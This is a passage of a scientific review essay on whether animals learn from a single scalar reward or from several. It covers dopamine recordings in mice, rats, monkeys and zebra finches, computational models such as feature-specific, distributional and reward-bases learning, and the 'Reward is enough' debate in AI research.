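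Duriez and colleagues adjusted the model to match rats' choices, then compared its prediction errors with dopamine recordings from earlier experiments. As in the recordings, the model responded strongly to sodium and lithium but not to potassium, and its responses to sodium shrank over ten squirts as the deficit became smaller. Matching the model to behaviour before comparing it with dopamine is sound. But the comparisons involved only five or six rats per group, and the model's results were scaled to match the recordings in one condition, so the lack of statistically significant differences is weak evidence of a close fit.

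The model includes only one need, so it cannot show whether needs merge. It would also fail Robinson and Berridge's test. The simulated rat stores a value for each drinking action and updates it only after performing the action, so a rat that had learned to avoid salt would have to try it again before the stored value changed. The model usefully predicts that rats short of salt should gradually stop drinking lithium solution if it is the only one available, as they learn that the taste no longer brings relief.

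### Hunger and thirst as states to escape

Different neurons initially signal hunger and thirst. Hunger activates AgRP neurons in the hypothalamus, named after a protein they make, while thirst activates neurons in the subfornical organ and nearby regions. Switching on the appropriate group can make a sated animal eat or drink.

Betley and colleagues tested whether hunger drives eating by making food more attractive or by being unpleasant. According to Hsu, McCutcheon and Roitman, Betley's team used light to activate AgRP neurons while animals ate a flavoured gel without nutrients or spent time in a particular place. The animals came to avoid both the flavour and the place, which suggests that activity in these neurons is unpleasant and that animals learn to do what ends it. Leib, Zimmerman and colleagues, in *The forebrain thirst circuit drives drinking through negative reinforcement*, reached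 a similar conclusion about thirst neurons.

This looks like drive reduction at the level of cells, except that the neurons' activity falls before the need is met. AgRP neurons become much less active when the animal sees food, before it eats. Thirst neurons become less active within seconds of the first drink, long before the water reaches the blood. Keramati and Gutkin's estimate of future relief can accommodate this timing if the neurons' activity reflects the need that will remain after the expected meal or drink. But if the unpleasant signal fades when food appears, something else must keep the animal eating.

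*Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal* offers an explanation by showing that activating AgRP neurons for a while before food was available increased eating after the stimulation had stopped. Mice made about 508 licks for water while experimenters stimulated their thirst neurons, compared with 3 in control animals, but an hour of stimulation beforehand did not increase later drinking. Hunger may thus both punish the animal for going without food and make food more rewarding for some time. Thirst seems to lack this lasting effect, so a formula with the same structure for every need may be too simple.

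### When needs compete

Two needs can affect each other before any reward arrives. *Thirst interneurons that promote water seeking and limit feeding behavior in Drosophila* describes neurons that make thirsty fruit flies look for water and limit their feeding. Such a circuit can settle a conflict without assigning a value to food or water, like the hormone that stops a sea slug from eating its own eggs.

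An animal with two needs must also have some way to switch between them. In the experiments by Richman and colleagues, mice that were both hungry and thirsty sought either food or water for long runs, then switched abruptly. Richman and colleagues explain this with a brain state that drifts at random across a landscape shaped by both needs, so the mouse stays with one goal until the drift carries it to the other. Both needs influence this one state, but it represents a current goal and need not be a reward from which the mouse learns.

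Hunger also makes animals take more risks. In *Hunger modulates exploration through suppression of dopamine signaling*, Kamath, Lodder and colleagues (2025) found that hunger changes how mice explore by lowering dopamine signalling in the tail of the striatum, its rearmost part. In other parts of the dopamine system, hunger increases the response to food. A need can therefore raise one dopamine signal and lower another, which is evidence against the idea that dopamine broadcasts a single signal to the whole brain. The mouse could still combine the two effects when it decides whether to approach.

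Hunger sometimes makes animals seek rewards that do not relieve it. Hsu, McCutcheon and Roitman describe rats that learned to press a lever for heroin and then spent 14 days without the drug. When the lever returned, rats on restricted food pressed it more than well-fed rats, although it no longer delivered heroin. Food restriction also strengthened rats' preference for places where they had received cocaine. Unlike a need that affected only food, Hull's general drive would predict these effects.

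The need for company may also be homeostatic, growing during isolation and fading with contact. In mice, the dopamine neurons that respond to food overlap with those that respond to other mice. Hunger increases the share that respond to both, as does contact with the opposite sex. Hunger may therefore change the response to company as well as to food, although it did not increase the response to water in Hsu and Bazzino's rats. Hunger seems to affect the response to some rewards besides food but not others. Neither Hull's single drive nor a set of completely separate drives can explain both results.

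### Shared neurons for cues

The most direct evidence on food and water comes from the experiment in which mice heard one tone for food and another for water. After a night without food, mice completed 68 per cent of food trials and 29 per cent of water trials. After a night without water, these figures were almost exactly reversed. *Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger* reports a matching effect on dopamine neurons. In thirsty mice, the neurons' combined activity peaked at 8.4 standard deviations above its resting level for the water tone and 4.4 for the food tone. In hungry mice, the peaks were 4.6 for water and 7.6 for food.

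Separate groups of neurons for food and water could have produced these averages, so the experimenters also imaged individual cells. In hungry mice, 72 per cent of 84 neurons responded to both tones, and in thirsty mice 62 per cent of 69 did. Cells that responded strongly to one tone also tended to respond strongly to the other. The response to one tone explained only 25 to 30 per cent of the variation in the response to the other, but it should have explained none if the cells were specialized for food or water.

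The experimenters then activated AgRP neurons in sated mice. The average response to the food tone rose from 2.4 to about 6 standard deviations, while the response to the water tone did not change significantly. This suggests that hunger acts on information about food before it reaches the shared dopamine neurons, or on the particular connections that carry it. If hunger simply made those neurons more excitable, it should have increased their response to both tones. Shizgal and Conover reached much the same conclusion from rats' choices between sugar, salt and electric current.

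This is good evidence that information about food and water converges on many of the same dopamine neurons. It does not show that those neurons represent the two on exactly the same scale, because the experimenters did not match the food and water for how much each mouse valued them.

### Separate neurons for what happens in the body

A drink continues to affect the body after the animal has tasted it. In *Dopamine subsystems that track internal states*, Grove, Gray and colleagues (2022) imaged dopamine neurons in thirsty mice that drank for five minutes. As the mice licked, 22 per cent of the neurons became active. About ten minutes after the mice began drinking, when the bottle was already gone, a second wave of activity appeared in 39 per cent of the neurons.

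The second wave of activity depended on water entering the blood. Water infused directly into the stomach also produced it, but a salty drink that dehydrates the body did not. Injections of water and of concentrated salt solution into the abdomen had opposite effects, and the neurons' activity followed the concentration of the blood. Activating thirst neurons in the subfornical organ did little by itself but amplified the response to water.

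Liquid food in the stomach activated different dopamine neurons from those activated by water. A cell's response to water in the stomach did not predict its response to food, and its activity during licking did not predict its activity afterwards. Errors in matching cells between days probably do not explain this, because the same method showed that cells activated by water in the stomach also tended to respond to injected water. Food in the gut caused dopamine release in the basolateral amygdala, a region involved in learning about flavours, while water in the gut caused it in several regions.

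Taste and nourishment can also affect dopamine in different parts of the striatum. Hsu, McCutcheon and Roitman describe an experiment in which a sweetener without calories increased dopamine in the lower part. Dopamine in the upper part increased only when the animals also received glucose through a tube into the stomach. When the experimenters paired the glucose with a bitter taste, dopamine rose in the upper part but not in the lower. If the brain computes a single reward, it would have to combine these signals later.

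Grove and colleagues showed that the late response to water matters for learning. They gave mice two flavoured solutions. Each lick of one triggered an infusion of water into the stomach, and each lick of the other triggered an infusion of salt solution. At first the mice could not tell from taste which flavour would relieve thirst, but after three days of training with each, they strongly preferred the one paired with water. They could learn this even with only ten minutes to drink. They did not learn it if the experimenters silenced dopamine neurons from minute 10 to minute 60, after the bottle was gone.

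This finding changes how to interpret the older experiments in which animals would not learn to peck a key or run down an alley for a delivery to the stomach. Animals can learn from rehydration if there is a flavour to associate with it. The finding also supports the assumption in Duriez and colleagues' model that an animal uses the later effects of a drink to correct its estimate of the taste's value.

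Separate signals of this kind are compatible with a single reward. Suppose an animal's reward is the fall in one overall drive, and it estimates that fall from taste. It still has to learn how much water and how much food each flavour brings, because a watery soup and a dry biscuit might reduce the drive equally today but by very different amounts tomorrow. One number could not correct both estimates, so the animal would need separate information about water and nutrients even if it combined them into one reward before choosing what to do.

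Grove and colleagues silenced dopamine neurons in general, not just those that respond to rehydration, so their experiment does not show that the rehydration-responsive neurons are used only for learning about water. Silencing only the rehydration-responsive neurons would be a better test. If the mice could no longer learn which flavours relieve thirst but still learned which ones bring nutrients, the brain would have a teaching signal specific to water.

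## 2016 to 2026: dopamine neurons that carry different signals

The anatomy of the dopamine system suggests that it broadcasts a single signal. A fairly small number of midbrain neurons supply much of the forebrain. The axon of one neuron branches through about a cubic millimetre of striatum, and the dopamine it releases diffuses beyond the nearest cells. Early recordings fitted this picture, because most of the neurons responded similarly to an unexpected reward, but the animals in those experiments mostly waited for a drink. In more complicated tasks, dopamine neurons differ from one another, and researchers disagree about what the differences mean. A brain could use many error signals to learn from a single reward, so the differences may be evidence against a broadcast signal without being evidence against a scalar reward.

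### Different errors from a single reward

In a 2019 study, Ben Engelhard and colleagues imaged dopamine neurons while mice ran on a ball through a virtual T-shaped maze. Towers appeared to the left and right of the stem, and a mouse got water if it turned towards the side with more towers. During the run, some neurons responded at particular positions, others to the mouse's movements or the direction it was facing, and others to towers on one side. At the end of the maze, the neurons responded much more similarly, and most were more active when the mouse got water than when it did not.

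The Transmitter reports that Engelhard took these puzzling data to the theorist Nathaniel Daw, who at first advised fitting them to the usual prediction-error model. That model has only one error at any moment, so it cannot explain why neurons differ. The feature-specific model, which Daw helped develop, uses the same arithmetic but divides it among many neurons.

The model describes the animal's situation by a list of features, φ₁, φ₂ and so on, such as its position and the number of towers it has seen on each side. The value of the situation is a weighted sum of the features. If there are N neurons and each receives one feature, neuron i signals

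δᵢ,ₜ = rₜ/N + wᵢ(γφᵢ,ₜ₊₁ − φᵢ,ₜ)

Here wᵢ is the weight the animal has learned for feature i. The N errors sum to the ordinary prediction error, because the shares of reward sum to rₜ and the weighted features sum to the total value.

Suppose there are two neurons, one for position and one for towers, and no discounting. As the mouse takes a step, position's contribution to value rises from 0.2 to 0.5 and the towers' contribution falls from 0.4 to 0.3. The errors are +0.3 and −0.1, which add up to 0.2, the rise in total value from 0.6 to 0.8. Then a reward of 1 arrives and the trial ends. Each neuron receives half the reward and subtracts its feature's latest contribution to value, so the errors are 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 and 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. They add up to the ordinary error, 1 − 0.8 = 0.2.

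The mouse data support one of the model's more specific predictions. If the neurons signal part of a prediction error, they should respond more to a tower on the side that is already ahead, which makes a correct choice more likely, than to one on the side that is behind, which makes it less likely. The neurons did respond much more strongly to towers on the side that was ahead, whereas a neuron that merely detected towers on the left would respond equally to all of them. *Pre-existing visual responses in a projection-defined dopamine population explain individual learning trajectories* adds weaker support from another part of the striatum, where dopamine signals responded to visual features. This fits the inputs the region gets from the visual cortex, but the signals might come from the superior colliculus, a visual centre in the midbrain, rather than through the circuit that the model describes.

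The reward rₜ enters the equation as one number, and every neuron gets the same share. The model therefore assumes that the brain has already combined food, water and any other rewards into this number. The similar responses at the end of the maze fit this assumption but do not test it. The only reward was water, so a brain with separate rewards for food and water might have responded in the same way.

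Neurons can also differ in their optimism, as in the model described earlier, in which some learn faster from positive errors and others from negative ones. Will Dabney and colleagues applied this idea, known as a distributional code, to dopamine in 2020. Each neuron's prediction V settles where the upward and downward corrections balance. If its learning rates for positive and negative errors are α₊ and α₋, and the reward is 0 or 10 with equal chance, this happens when

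α₊(10 − V) = α₋V, so V = 10α₊/(α₊ + α₋)

If the reward were always 5, every neuron would learn to predict 5, whatever its bias. The spread of predictions therefore carries information about risk that an average would lose. But all the neurons predict the same reward, so finding a distributional code would not show that the brain has more than one reward.

### A separate signal for threats

Dopamine signals in the tail of the striatum are harder to reconcile with a single reward. In *Dopamine in the tail of the striatum facilitates avoidance in threat–reward conflicts*, Tsutsui-Kimura, Tian and colleagues (2025) let thirsty mice leave a shelter to fetch water from an open arena. In some sessions, a "monster" object stood at the far end. When a mouse crossed an invisible line, the object charged back and forth with a loud noise until the mouse returned to its shelter.

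The monster never hurt the mice, but on the first day they increasingly turned back before reaching the line. Over later sessions they fetched the water more often. They still returned home faster than when there was no monster, so they seem to have learned to tolerate the threat without forgetting it.

The experimenters recorded dopamine in the tail of the striatum in 19 mice. It rose sharply when the monster charged but did not respond to water in sessions without the monster. In the neighbouring dorsolateral striatum, where they recorded only three mice, dopamine responded to water but not detectably to the monster. A bigger monster produced more dopamine in the tail and more avoidance, and the mice with the largest dopamine responses avoided the monster most. The experimenters also found that dopamine in the tail promoted avoidance even when this meant the mice got less water.

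If the brain treated a threat as a negative reward and broadcast a single error signal, dopamine in the tail should have fallen when the monster charged. The tail does not seem to carry the usual signal with its sign reversed either, because dopamine there should then have fallen when a mouse got water. Watabe-Uchida, one of the experimenters, had earlier described dopamine learning as having at least two axes, one for reward and one for threat.

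"Threat" may be too narrow a name for the second axis. Tsutsui-Kimura and colleagues also measured dopamine across the striatum in 66 mice as the animals heard tones and received water. The tail was the only region where louder tones produced more dopamine. The signal there may therefore reflect how intense or conspicuous an event is, which in nature often helps predict danger.

Later experiments suggest that the two systems overlap. In *Dopamine in the ventral and tail of striatum supports global and local*, Green, Iyer and colleagues (2026) destroyed the dopamine neurons that supply the ventral striatum, the lower part usually associated with reward. The mice became worse at both pursuing distant water and avoiding the monster. Dopamine in the ventral striatum tracked how fast a mouse was moving towards its current goal, whether water or shelter. Dopamine in the tail tracked how close the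 monster was and which way the mouse was facing.

The ventral signal looks more like a common measure of value than a signal for water alone, because reaching safety affected it in the same way as reaching a drink. A defender of scalar reward could say that the ventral striatum determines what is best overall and the tail supplies an alarm, but the alarm also affects learning. In *Competing valence-related roles of dopamine in the tail of the striatum*, mice smelled odours before either an unpleasant puff of air or a drink of water. Dopamine in the tail responded strongly to the puff at first and less with repetition. When the experimenters prevented this decline, the mice adapted less to the puffs and learned less well about the water.

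### Errors about actions and neutral events

Some dopamine signals in the tail of the striatum seem to concern neither threats nor rewards. In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) trained mice to go to a left or right port depending on whether a burst of tones was mostly high or mostly low. Dopamine in the tail rose as the mouse turned away from the recorded side of the brain, whether or not the turn brought a reward.

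They interpret this as an action prediction error, the difference between what the animal does and what it was expected to do in that situation. If a mouse has turned left after half of the high tones so far, turning left again produces an error of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Once the prediction has risen to 0.9, the same turn produces an error of 0.1. Learning from this error makes the mouse more likely to repeat the turn, even if it brought no reward.

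The recordings matched several predictions of this account. The signal shrank as the mice learned the task, and it was smaller when a mouse had just made the same turn after the same sound. When white noise replaced a familiar sound, the same movement again produced a large signal. Unexpectedly large or small rewards made no significant difference to the signal. However, the experimenters had excluded eight mice whose recordings did show responses to reward, because other laboratories had found no such responses in the tail. They imaged six of the eight to confirm that the probes had missed the tail. This exclusion weakens the evidence that the tail does not respond to reward, although Tsutsui-Kimura's team also found no response to water there.

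Stimulating dopamine release in the tail of the striatum as mice chose a port in response to a sound gradually biased them towards choosing that port when they heard the sound again. Stimulation when they learned the outcome had no such effect, and the mice neither sought out nor avoided places where they received it. So the signal can teach an animal without being pleasant or unpleasant.

A learner with only this signal would never master the task, because it would start by going left and right equally often and keep doing so. In simulations, Greenstreet and colleagues combined it with a second learner that used ordinary reward. The second learner discovered which choices were rewarded, the first came to repeat them, and the pair learned faster than the reward learner alone. The mice showed a similar sequence. Silencing neurons in the tail of the striatum had little effect early in training,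 but consistently disrupted their choices once they were right about 65 per cent of the time.

This is good evidence that dopamine carries more than one teaching signal. It is weaker evidence against a single reward, because in the simulations the habit learner adds no goal and mostly preserves behavior already learned from reward. Greenstreet and colleagues also saw responses to threats in the same region of the same mice. They suggest that different dopamine neurons may carry the two signals to that region.

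Dopamine may also help animals learn about things that have no value. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, gave rats pairs of neutral cues. Dopamine release later reflected errors in predicting reward, but it first reflected errors in predicting the neutral cues, which would not be expected if the brain predicted only reward.

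One practical reason to train perception on something other than reward is that an animal might otherwise learn not to notice threats. In *Reward Is Not Enough* (2021), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes imagines a camper who hears scuttling, opens his eyes and sees a huge spider. If the unpleasant shock changed his whole brain to make such shocks less likely, he might learn not to camp there, but he might also learn to keep his eyes shut or to stop recognizing spiders.

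Some researchers do not think such findings call for a new theory. In *Explaining dopamine through prediction errors and beyond*, Gershman, Assad and colleagues (2024) concede that the original account of reward prediction errors is probably too simple, but they defend a modified version. They apply it to dopamine's responses to sights and movements and to its gradual rise as an animal approaches a reward.

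### Birds that judge their own song

A young male zebra finch memorizes the song of an adult, often his father, and learns to copy it over the next couple of months without being fed for singing well. Gadagkar's *Dopamine for performance evaluation* describes experiments, the first published in 2016, on the dopamine neurons that supply Area X, a part of the striatum specialized for song. On half of the occasions when a bird sang a particular syllable, the experimenters played a snippet of another syllable over it, so that he seemed to have made a mistake.

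The neurons became less active after a distorted syllable and more active when the syllable came out normally, at the moment when a distortion might have occurred. If a normal syllable is worth 1 and a distorted one 0, a bird that hears distortions half the time expects 0.5, so a normal syllable produces an error of +0.5. If distortions occur only 20 per cent of the time, the bird expects 0.8 and the error should be +0.2. The experimenters tested this by distorting a second syllable 20 per cent of the time, and the response to its normal version was smaller.

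Two other groups showed that the signal can change the song. When they stimulated dopamine release in Area X after high-pitched versions of a syllable, the birds began to sing it higher. The signal also seems to matter in development, since young birds that lost these neurons made worse copies of their tutors' songs. *Correctness is its own reward* argues that such a learner must construct an internal reward, presumably by comparing what it hears with a memory of how the song should sound.

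That could still be one component of a single overall reward. Byrnes argues against this because the bird must learn both how to sing each note and whether to practise or look for food. If practising is more rewarding the better the song sounds, the bird learns which notes to sing, but practice appeals least to the worst singers, who need it most. If practising is more rewarding the worse the song sounds, bad singers will practise, but they will also learn to sing badly. Rewarding improvement does not work either, because a bird that improves slowly would lose interest. Byrnes concludes that the part of the brain that controls the notes and the part that decides whether to practise need different rewards.

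The conflict remains if the two rewards are added. Suppose each practice session earns a reward equal to the quality of the song, between 0 and 1, plus a bonus of twice the amount by which the bird's recent average falls short of 1. A bird whose songs score 0.2 gets 0.2 + 1.6 = 1.8 per session, and one whose songs score 0.9 gets 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1. The poor singer has more reason to practise, as he should. But a bird that maximized reward over the long run would remain a poor singer to keep the bonus.

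Byrnes presents this as an argument about what is feasible. A bird whose only reward was finding a mate could in principle learn that months of practice help him find one, so a single reward could be enough. Separate signals make the problem much easier, because with a single reward the bird would have to connect a note he sang as a youngster with a mate he won as an adult.

Later experiments on courtship partly support this division. Experimenters let thirsty male finches drink, sing or court a female, and recorded dopamine in Area X and in a nearby part of the striatum that has no connection with the song system. Dopamine signals about song errors appeared only in Area X. This fits Byrnes's proposal that song quality should not train the choice between activities, although the experiments did not establish that the second area makes that choice. Responses to water cues appeared in both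 areas, so Area X is evidently not reserved for song.

The signals also changed with the bird's priorities. When a female was present, responses to water cues and to song errors both shrank. Her calls produced large bursts of dopamine, mainly in Area X and when they overlapped with the male's singing. Gadagkar concludes that the dopamine system handles competing goals in two ways, by sending some signals only to particular areas and by retuning signals to the bird's current priority. Retuning is compatible with a single reward whose components change in weight, but sending a signal to only one area conflicts with the idea of a broadcast reward signal.

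### One prediction error for each kind of reward

The reward bases model of Millidge and colleagues gives the brain several rewards from the start. The model has a separate reward rᵢ for each need, such as food or water, and learns a separate value Vᵢ from a separate error:

δᵢ = rᵢ + γVᵢ(next state) − Vᵢ(current state)

new Vᵢ = Vᵢ + αδᵢ

As explained earlier, the total weights each value by the current need.

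A hypothetical mouse is equally hungry and thirsty, so food and water each have a weight of 1. A tone has always brought two units of water, so the tone's values are 2 for water and 0 for food. One day it brings two units of food instead. The water error is 0 − 2 = −2 and the food error is 2 − 0 = +2. With a learning rate of 0.5, both values become 1, and the total is still 2. A mouse with a single combined reward expected 2 and received 2, so its error is 0 and its value estimate does not change.

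If the mouse later ate until the weight given to food fell to zero, the separate learners would value the tone at 1, because it might bring either outcome. The learner with one stored total would still value it at 2.

The basic version of the model learns as much about food when the animal is full as when it is hungry. Real animals often don't. In one experiment that Millidge and colleagues describe, animals that had learned about a food cue while full later showed a dopamine response to the food but not to the cue, as if they had never learned what it meant. To account for this, a second version multiplies each error by the current need:

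need-weighted error = mᵢδᵢ

In this model, a large need speeds up learning and a need of zero prevents it. But the rats that suddenly sought out a lever for salt had learned about it when they did not need salt, so a lack of need cannot prevent learning for every reward. The model can explain their behavior only if their need weight during training was not zero.

The three models' predictions differ most clearly when a reward arrives, especially when the animal gets an equally valuable reward of the wrong kind.

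| Model | Rewards | Why neurons differ | If equally valued food replaces expected water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature-specific | One | They receive different features of the situation | Each responds as it would to the water |
| Distributional | One | Some are more optimistic than others | Each responds as it would to the water |
| Reward bases | Several | They favour different kinds of reward | Those that favour food rise, and those that favour water fall |

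Recordings have not yet provided this test. The best evidence for reward bases comes from Millidge and colleagues' reanalysis of recordings from 19 dopamine neurons in one monkey. Five pictures predicted different amounts of juice or banana. The monkey preferred the largest amount of each to all the other rewards, so if the neurons carried a single prediction error, those that responded strongly to the picture for one of these two rewards should also have responded strongly to the picture for the other. Across the neurons, however, responses to the two pictures were almost uncorrelated. The analysts shuffled the trials between the two pictures 1,000 times, and every shuffle gave a higher correlation than the real data.

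Every neuron was sensitive to value, but in 7 of the 19 the strength of the effect also depended on whether the picture meant juice or banana. One neuron fired below its resting rate for the largest piece of banana, the monkey's second-favourite reward. This result fits neurons that carry different mixtures of food and juice errors better than it fits neurons devoted to one or the other. Millidge and colleagues showed in a simulation that a network could learn separate values from such mixtures, even with random connections from the dopamine neurons to the striatum.

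Differences in optimism would not readily explain the missing correlation, because an optimistic neuron should respond less than others to both pictures. The feature-specific model is a more serious alternative, because it also allows neurons to differ in their responses to the pictures, and the analysis covered only those responses, before any food or juice arrived. Millidge and colleagues checked whether neurons simply preferred particular pictures, and found that the type and value of the reward explained the responses more simply. But the type of reward that the monkey expected could itself be one of the features. Only the neurons' responses to the reward itself could show whether they were tracking features or several separate rewards.

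*Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger* also reports responses to reward delivery in mice that heard one tone for food and another for water. In hungry mice, the average response at delivery was larger for food (2.6 standard deviations) than for water (1.4). In thirsty mice, the two were almost identical, at about 2.8 each, although the water tone had produced a much larger response than the food tone. Neither kind of model predicts this pattern without further assumptions. Differences in how mice eat and drink may have affected it, and the experimenters had not matched the food and water for value.

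In *Dopaminergic responses to identity prediction errors depend differently on the orbitofrontal cortex and hippocampus*, Takahashi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) changed either the number or the flavour of the drops that rats expected. Dopamine neurons fired more after extra drops, as the usual theory predicts, but also after a change of flavour. The response to flavour may not be evidence for several rewards, because two flavours of drink may well serve the same need. It could instead signal an error in predicting the taste itself, like the errors about neutral cues that Costa and colleagues found.

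An experiment with food and water would therefore have to compare the responses of individual neurons, not just look for an extra burst of firing. Suppose one neuron weights food errors by 0.8 and water errors by 0.2, and another does the reverse. When two units of food replace two units of water, the first neuron signals 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 2 = +1.2 and the second signals −1.2. Their average is zero, which is also what a single reward predicts, so a probe that pooled their activity would miss the difference.

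## 2021 to 2022: "Reward is enough" and the biological reply

While neuroscientists were finding that dopamine neurons carry different signals, David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton of the AI company DeepMind argued that a single reward is enough for intelligence. Their 2021 paper, *Reward is enough*, takes many of its examples from animals. In a 2022 reply in the journal *Autonomous Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, Peter Vamplew and eleven co-authors argued that animals have many objectives, which no single number can replace.

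### A squirrel with one goal

Silver and colleagues hypothesize that intelligence, along with abilities such as perception and language, "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward by an agent" in its environment. In their framework, reward is a scalar and the agent is only the decision-maker, so an animal's body counts as part of its environment.

In Silver and colleagues' main example, the agent is a squirrel's brain and its goal is to minimize hunger. To do this well, the squirrel must recognize good nuts, handle them, plan where to hide them, remember the hiding places, and bluff so that others do not steal its store. It needs no separate reward for seeing or remembering. Silver and colleagues add that a single goal explains why the squirrel has these abilities, whereas a separate goal for each would only describe what each one does.

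"Reward is enough" treats hunger as only one possible reward for the squirrel. Maximizing survival time or reproductive success, or minimizing pain, would also produce perception, movement and skill with objects. It suggests that even an agent rewarded only for collecting round pebbles might need to understand tides, use vehicles and build a company. So the hypothesis is mainly about what would be sufficient for intelligence.

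This makes the example weak evidence about real squirrels. If many different rewards would produce the same abilities, we cannot infer from those abilities which reward an animal has, or how many. For example, a squirrel with separate rewards for food, water and safety would also need to remember where it had hidden its nuts.

Silver and colleagues are also inconsistent about what the squirrel maximizes, giving it as satiation in the text but as food consumption in a caption. Of the two goals, only maximizing satiation would lead the squirrel to stop eating when full.

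A squirrel rewarded only for satiation still has a reason to drink, because it gets no more reward once it dies. Suppose each well-fed day gives a reward of 1 and the daily discount factor is 0.9. A squirrel that never looks for water eats well for three days and then dies, for a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. One that spends half its time finding water gets only 0.5 a day, but over a long life its return approaches 5. Drinking therefore increases the return even though water itself isn't rewarded. But a squirrel could hardly learn this by trial and error, because experiencing the full consequence of not drinking would kill it. A reward can therefore specify good behaviour without giving an animal a practical way to learn it.

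The hypothesis Silver and colleagues propose in "Reward is enough" is "agnostic to the nature of the agent", so it does not require the agent to learn. They also conjecture that a powerful agent learning by trial and error in a rich environment would develop general intelligence. Their best example is AlphaZero, a program that received +1 for winning a board game, −1 for losing and 0 until the game ended. It learned openings, tactics and when to play safe. But AlphaZero could lose a game and start another. Silver and colleagues accept that a newborn gazelle may need to run from a lion before it has had any chance to learn, and they do not guarantee how fast an agent would learn.

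"Reward is enough" also describes evolution in terms of reward. Natural selection can be seen as maximizing reproductive success, which makes fitness one possible reward behind natural intelligence. In this account, fitness may explain the brain a baby is born with, while learning from an internal reward may explain how it develops into an adult's. Hunger, for example, could be such a reward even though it isn't directly connected to reproduction.

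### Goals and abilities

The reward-is-enough hypothesis is easy to confuse with the older reward hypothesis, which Sutton put forward in 2004, according to Taha's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*. The older hypothesis is that every goal can be expressed as a reward, while the newer one is about the abilities that arise from pursuing any one such goal.

Either hypothesis could be true without the other. A squirrel that minimizes hunger would still need a good memory even if some goals can't be expressed as a single reward, and simple rewards might never produce language even if every goal can be. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) sets out to specify exactly when the older hypothesis holds, and *The Reward Hypothesis is False* argues that no scalar reward can express certain tasks with several objectives. Neither result would show that a squirrel needs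 more than one reward to become intelligent.

Another difficulty is that the phrase "can be understood as" is ambiguous. In TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), Herbert Roitblat called the hypothesis "so vague as to be almost meaningless" and complained that Silver and colleagues kept asserting it instead of offering specific evidence. The complaint is fair if the hypothesis means only that some reward can describe any animal's behaviour. But it could also mean that one simple reward, specified in advance, accounts for the animal's abilities, or that the animal learns during its life from one combined reward. These stronger claims could be false, and biological evidence bears on them.

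Vamplew and colleagues accept more of the hypothesis than their title suggests. They agree that a scalar reward is enough for knowledge, learning and imitation, and that it can lead agents to develop a language, though not one as complex as human language. Their main objection is to the word "scalar". They point out that a scalar reward is a vector with one component, so learning from a single reward is the special case, whereas Silver and colleagues treat learning with several objectives as the special case. Vamplew and colleagues are right about the mathematics, but it doesn't show which kind of reward animals have.

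### Evolution's objective and the animal's

Vamplew and colleagues begin their biological case by distinguishing evolution from the animals it produced. Evolution selects for reproduction, but an animal need not represent reproduction as a goal. It finds sex and contact with its young rewarding because those tendencies helped its ancestors reproduce.

Silver and colleagues also distinguish fitness from the reward an animal learns from, so this does not contradict them. But it does mean they can't use their clearest natural example of a single quantity as evidence about what happens inside an animal.

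In another reply, *Reward Is Not Enough* (2022), Vacslav Glukhov of JPMorgan Chase denies that evolution maximizes reproductive success. Glukhov notes that plants far outweigh other forms of life, and that primates mostly have one or two young at a time where their ancestors had litters. Neither fact is strong evidence, because total weight does not measure how well a trait spreads within a population, and a parent with fewer young may raise more of them to adulthood. Glukhov argues more convincingly that most genetic variation has little effect on fitness, so not every trait exists because selection favoured it. This weakens the claim that evolution maximizes fitness perfectly, but selection could still favour fitness in the traits it does affect.

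Glukhov also argues that the advantages and disadvantages of an ability such as eyesight have no common unit. A spider that hunts by feeling vibrations in its web would gain something from sharper eyes, but it would have to maintain them. But offspring can serve as the unit for natural selection, as they do in McNamara and Houston's models, so the spider does not have to make the comparison itself.

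### Many needs and changing priorities

Vamplew and colleagues next point to the number of primary reinforcers, the things that animals find rewarding without learning to. These include food, drink, company and sex, and each may cover several needs. Food, for example, must supply many nutrients. Even salt involves several signals, which come from taste receptors, sensations in the body after eating, and detectors of how concentrated the blood is. Humans also seem to have distinct moral and life goals. One study that Vamplew and colleagues cite identified ten basic values, including security, pleasure and autonomy.

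A single reward number can depend on many needs, as in Keramati and Gutkin's model, so a long list of needs does not imply several rewards. The three salt signals may be early and late evidence about one need. People who hold ten distinct values might still combine them into one overall preference when they choose.

Vamplew and colleagues also use Silver and colleagues' list of possible rewards for a squirrel as evidence against them. They treat survival, reproduction and freedom from pain as competing objectives, so a scalar agent must pick one or combine them. But Silver and colleagues offered these as alternatives, any one of which would produce intelligence. The objection applies to real squirrels, which feel both hunger and pain, but it rests on a misreading of the argument, which is about what would be sufficient for intelligence.

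Vamplew and colleagues also argue from the different timescales of pain and hunger. Pain calls for an immediate response, while an animal can put off eating for hours or days. They conclude that a single reward signal could not combine the two.

The conclusion does not follow, even for a weighted sum with fixed weights. Suppose an animal loses 5 units of reward per minute from a thorn in its paw and 0.01 per minute from mild hunger. It needs one minute to remove the thorn and twenty to eat. If it removes the thorn first, it loses 1 × 5 + 21 × 0.01 = 5.21 units in total. If it eats first, it loses 21 × 5 + 20 × 0.01 = 105.2. An agent that maximized the single combined reward would therefore remove the thorn before eating.

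A difference in discounting would be a more serious problem. An animal might discount future pain by half at each step, and future food by only a tenth. Suppose it must choose between avoiding 10 units of pain and getting 5 units of food, both two steps away. The pain counts for 10 × 0.5² = 2.5 and the food for 5 × 0.9² = 4.05, so the animal prefers the food. When both are immediate, they count for 10 and 5, and it prefers to avoid the pain. A single reward with one discount rate could not produce this reversal unless the reward itself changed in the meantime, because equal delays shrink both outcomes by the same proportion. Experimenters could look for such reversals, but showing that pain is more urgent than hunger would not establish them.

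The argument from context is more successful. Vamplew and colleagues cite evidence that activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex reflects a higher value for food when a person is hungry, so the relative weights of different needs keep changing. This refutes any account in which the weights are fixed. An animal that always valued a unit of food and a unit of water equally would take two units of food over one of water even while dying of thirst.

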